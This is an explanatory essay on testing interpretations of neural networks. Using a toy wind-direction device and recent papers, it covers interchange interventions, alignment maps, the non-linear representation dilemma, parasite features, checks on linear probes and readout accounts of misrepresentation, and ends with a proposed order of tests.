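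Counting bits also helps to decide when an exception belongs in the code. Recording the wind direction on 1,000 occasions takes 2,000 bits. Someone who knows the faulty producer's states still needs about 1,360 bits to list the winds exactly, so most of the information in the "error-free" reading comes from the interpreter's own list. Suppose a different producer swaps N and S whenever it rains. One table for dry weather and another for rain take about 9 bits in total, however long the record is. It makes sense to treat the faulty producer's random mistakes as errors, but to treat the swap as part of the code if the reader can also tell when it is raining.

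Many decoders are neural networks, whose choices are harder to count. Testing on held-out cases will still expose a decoder that has memorised its examples. But a powerful decoder can learn to do the system's work itself, for instance by calculating the wind direction from a raw sensor signal that no later part of the device could interpret. It would then do well on new cases without revealing any code that the device uses.

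### Moving a state from one run to another

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple procedure correctly describes a more complicated system. It requires that changing a step of the procedure has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the system. The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which copies a state from one run into another.

Suppose an interpreter thinks that the wind device finds the direction of the wind, D, and then closes the shutters on side D. If the producer and reader have both shifted, the test goes like this:

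1. Run the device with a north wind. The state is E and the north shutters close.
2. Run it with an east wind and record the state, which is S.
3. Repeat the north-wind run, but replace the state with S before the reader uses it.
4. Work out what the procedure would do if D changed from north to east, which is to close the east shutters. Check whether the device does the same.

It does, because the shifted reader closes the east side on S. The interpreter repeats this for other pairs of winds. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of outputs that match the procedure, and the table gives it for the 12 ordered pairs of different winds.

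| Device | Wind read correctly with the best table | Interchange accuracy | Correct shutters |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Producer and reader both shifted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the producer shifted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| As designed, but a second wire controls the shutters | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Faulty producer, original reader | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Copying the state changes nothing when a second wire controls the shutters. If only the producer has shifted, copying the state changes which shutters close, but the side that closes is always one place clockwise from the correct one. A procedure that closes the side clockwise of the wind would score 100% on this device. The test can therefore establish which procedure a device carries out, but whether the result is a misreading also depends on what the shutters are for.

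This test doesn't use the labels, so the first two devices get the same score. To test a table of labels, the interpreter instead sets the state that the table lists for a particular wind, as the experimenter with the old probe did, and checks which shutters close.

A neural network seldom has a separate activation for each variable. Suppose a layer has two activations whose sum records the wind and whose difference records the temperature. Copying either activation from another run would change both quantities. To change only the wind, the interpreter converts each run's state into a sum and a difference, copies the sum, and converts back. If the original state is (3, 1) and the other run's state is (1, 5), the sum changes from 4 to 6 and the difference stays at 2, which gives the state (4, 2).

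This conversion is an alignment map between the network's states and the variables of the proposed procedure, and it has to be reversible. *Distributed alignment search* keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the map until the exchanges produce the outputs that the procedure predicts. In the version that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes, the search learns a few perpendicular directions to exchange, much as a rotation would pick them out. Because the map is trained to pass the test, a map with enough freedom might pass it for any procedure.

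### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen. If there is no limit on the alignment map, then any network can match any procedure for its task in every interchange between real inputs. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite pieces of text can.
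- Two different inputs never produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to carry out the procedure's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Every input has its own state, so an unlimited map can treat each input separately. Each output also has at least one state that leads to it, so the map can always send an exchange to a state that gives the required result. Such a map is like the wind decoder with a separate entry for every occasion.

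Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps to see whether they could be found in practice, which the theorem doesn't show. In one task, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to classify whether the pairs were both matched or both mismatched, as opposed to one of each. Interchange accuracy with rotations fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there, but accuracy with flexible non-linear maps was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

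No kind of map worked for one procedure, which required the network to keep a copy of the first object. Accuracy stayed at around 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for this procedure, since the information did seem to be in the network.

They also tested whether language models with 31 to 410 million parameters could name the receiver in sentences where one named person gives something to another. Only the two larger models learned to do this, but flexible maps matched the proposed procedure perfectly even in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, but they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

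An interpreter who allows only linear maps may miss a code that isn't linear, but allowing any map makes it possible to confirm any hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide which maps to allow. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and proposed remedies such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, or counting the bits needed to describe the probe and its mistakes, but none of these settled the argument.

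These maps passed tests on held-out examples, so an ordinary held-out test isn't enough for a decoder this flexible. But their accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from their training data, so the held-out cases have to differ in content from the training cases. The interpreter should also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network for comparison.

### Restricting the map

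The most obvious way to limit a decoder is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues see some justification for this because later parts of a system can easily use information that a linear rule can extract. They knew of no variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found such codes in small networks trained to repeat sequences.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also produce false results. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a language model's state contains two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman, and nothing later in the model uses it. The second, n, is −1 for any singular subject and determines the verb. The model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive.

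Someone proposes the absurd rule that women take plural verbs, and uses a map that converts the state (g, n) into (g, n − g). For "man", the state (−1, −1) becomes (−1, 0). Copying g from a sentence about a woman gives (1, 0). Converting back gives n = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model writes "are". Copying g from the man's sentence into the woman's gives "is". Every exchange between a man and a woman matches the rule because the map links two numbers that are unrelated in the model.

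Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. They proved that a linear map can join the two if the inputs are well enough separated, and they found such a map for the gender rule in the language model Pythia-1b.

Another of their examples is more plausible than the gender rule, which nobody would believe. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B also keeps track of a carry, replacing it with the carry of 0 from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the carry, but a slightly more flexible linear map produced the expected changes.

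The model doesn't seem to depend on the two directions the map used. Removing them lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was also perpendicular to the one that changed the answer by ten. In a genuine case, where a singular or plural subject determined the form of the verb, the same direction could both separate the two kinds of subject and change the verb. Perpendicular directions are therefore a warning sign, although unrelated directions need not be perpendicular.

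### Testing more than the output

An interchange test usually changes only the part that supposedly holds the variable, then checks only the final output. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than 30 measures of whether an explanation is valid, using ten simulated systems whose workings they knew. For each system, they also made versions in which the explanation was wrong. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated right explanations from wrong ones, and only when the interventions also altered the parts that the explanation leaves out.

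In the wind device, this means changing the signal in the second wire as well as the state. If the explanation is right, changing the wire's signal should make no difference. Interchange accuracy also doesn't test the intermediate steps, even when it is perfect. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a system and a procedure under interventions doesn't necessarily establish where each variable is in the system.

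Geiger and colleagues reply differently to the 2025 theorem. They accept that, with unlimited maps, nearly every network carries out every suitable procedure in a minimal sense, since the map lets someone control the network. But they argue that few of these descriptions explain much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a map fitted to one set of inputs usually can't.

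For example, a child who can judge whether two pairs of shapes and faces are alike should also manage with arrows, if the child really compares each pair and then compares the results. Huang and others, cited by Geiger and colleagues, found that locating variables with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency. This reply fits the failure of flexible maps on new names. It also means that an interpreter can't judge a decoder solely by how well it fits the data it was fitted to.

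### What a successful linear probe leaves open

A linear probe has much less freedom than a deep network, but it still has a lot when the layer has hundreds of activations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) that even random networks can pass a probe test. If a network computes enough different random functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will closely approximate almost any quantity that varies smoothly with the input. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden numbers almost perfectly from a random network with about 100 activations.

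They propose three further checks:

- *Reverse predictivity* uses the property to predict the whole state. If wind direction accounts for 2 units of variance in the state and other things account for 98, a probe may read the wind perfectly, but the reverse R² is only 0.02.
- *Spectral concentration* measures whether the directions in which the state varies most are linear functions of the property.
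- *Transfer* tests a probe from one setting in another where the same properties look different.

In the simulation, the probe R² was about 1 for both a trained network and a random one, each with 1,024 activations. The reverse R² was 0.99 for the trained network and about 0.2 for the random one. When the network was trained without a penalty on large weights, the reverse R² was only 0.78, though the probe was just as accurate.

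Kutluozen and colleagues then examined DINOv3, a pretrained image model, using computer-drawn scenes of people and animals. A probe recovered their positions with an R² of 0.88, but the reverse R² was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy. In one of the two drawing styles, the positions explained 35% as much variance as the best equally large set of linear factors could, against 5% in the untrained copy. When the researchers tested probes on the other drawing style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. Pretraining had organised the states partly around position, but most of their variation came from other things.

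These checks can disprove, but not prove, that a property linearly dominates the states. A property that fails them may still be important, because a reader can use a direction with very little variance, and a property that follows a curve can score badly even if the network represents it accurately.

### How a reading can leave room for error

A decoder that can never find an error isn't much use for deciding whether a system makes errors. On the causal account that Geiger and colleagues defend, a state represents a property if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The last condition brings back the disjunction problem. Suppose one mismatched pair of faces puts a network into its usual state for "same". A procedure with that exception built in describes the network more accurately than the simple procedure does, and under the more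 accurate procedure the state is correct.

An interpreter can therefore find an error only by preferring the less exact description. Geiger and colleagues suggest this preference could be justified if the larger system treats the response as a mistake and tends to correct it, or if the simpler procedure predicts more. The bit count for the wind device supports the second reason, since a list of irregular exceptions takes about as much information to state as it supplies and doesn't help with new cases.

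In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) propose instead that a state's content is whatever can be read out of it. Under a readout method π, a state h represents s when π(h) = s. The state misrepresents the input if s differs from the true value and π reads at least two different values correctly on other inputs. When someone sees a rope and reports a snake, the brain state misrepresents the rope as a snake. In a dream about a dog, the state represents a dog even though no dog caused it.

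Onoo and colleagues argue that causal views can't explain such cases, but they are arguing against the view that a state represents whatever input produced it. Geiger and colleagues also consider the state's later effects, so their account doesn't have this problem.

The readout proposal explains how the same content can belong to many different states. Onoo and colleagues added noise to the activations of image networks and then searched for the image whose activations were closest to the noisy ones. In the lower and middle layers of one network, they recovered the original image accurately even when the correlation between the clean and noisy activations was only about 0.3.

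The difficulty is choosing π, because every state of the shifted wind device is a misrepresentation under the old labels but none is under the new table. The proposal is much more informative if π is the system's own reader or, as in the rope example, the person's report. It is much less informative if π is the image search, which looks for an input that would have produced the state. Without added noise, the search will normally find the real input, so the network could hardly ever count as wrong.

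### An order for the tests

The following steps combine these checks. An interpreter who starts with the later ones may spend a lot of effort explaining a state that the system doesn't use.

1. Measure outward success on a task that needs every distinction the code is thought to make. If the system fails, this rules out a changed code that works for that task. If it succeeds, this rules out a misreading that affects the task, but the output may still come by another route.
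2. Choose the type of decoder in advance, fit it to some tagged cases and test it on others with different content. Do the same with an untrained copy of the system, or with shuffled tags. If the old labels pass, there is no sign of a new code. If only a new table passes, and does clearly better than the controls, random error can't explain why the old labels failed. If nothing passes, this rules out only the codes that this type of decoder could express.
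3. Exchange states between runs. If the output never changes, the reader isn't using the state, so the state can't be causing a misreading or supporting a changed code. If the output changes as the new table predicts, this is evidence against a misreading. If it changes regularly but to the wrong result, the system is misreading the state.
4. Remove the directions that the alignment map found, and separately alter the parts that the proposed code leaves out. If the system works just as well without those directions, the map may have created the connection itself. If the other parts affect the result, the proposed code is incomplete.
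5. Sort the remaining failures by input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses interchange results to find groups of inputs on which a proposed procedure is nearly perfect. If the other inputs follow a regular table of their own, they belong to a further part of the code. Failures that stay irregular, and that no rule predicts on new cases, are best counted as errors.
6. Predict what will happen in a situation that nobody has tried, and then try it. If someone turns the wind device's roof sensor by a quarter turn, the new code predicts which shutters will close for each wind. A wrong prediction rules out the code as a general account of the device, even if it fits every earlier observation.
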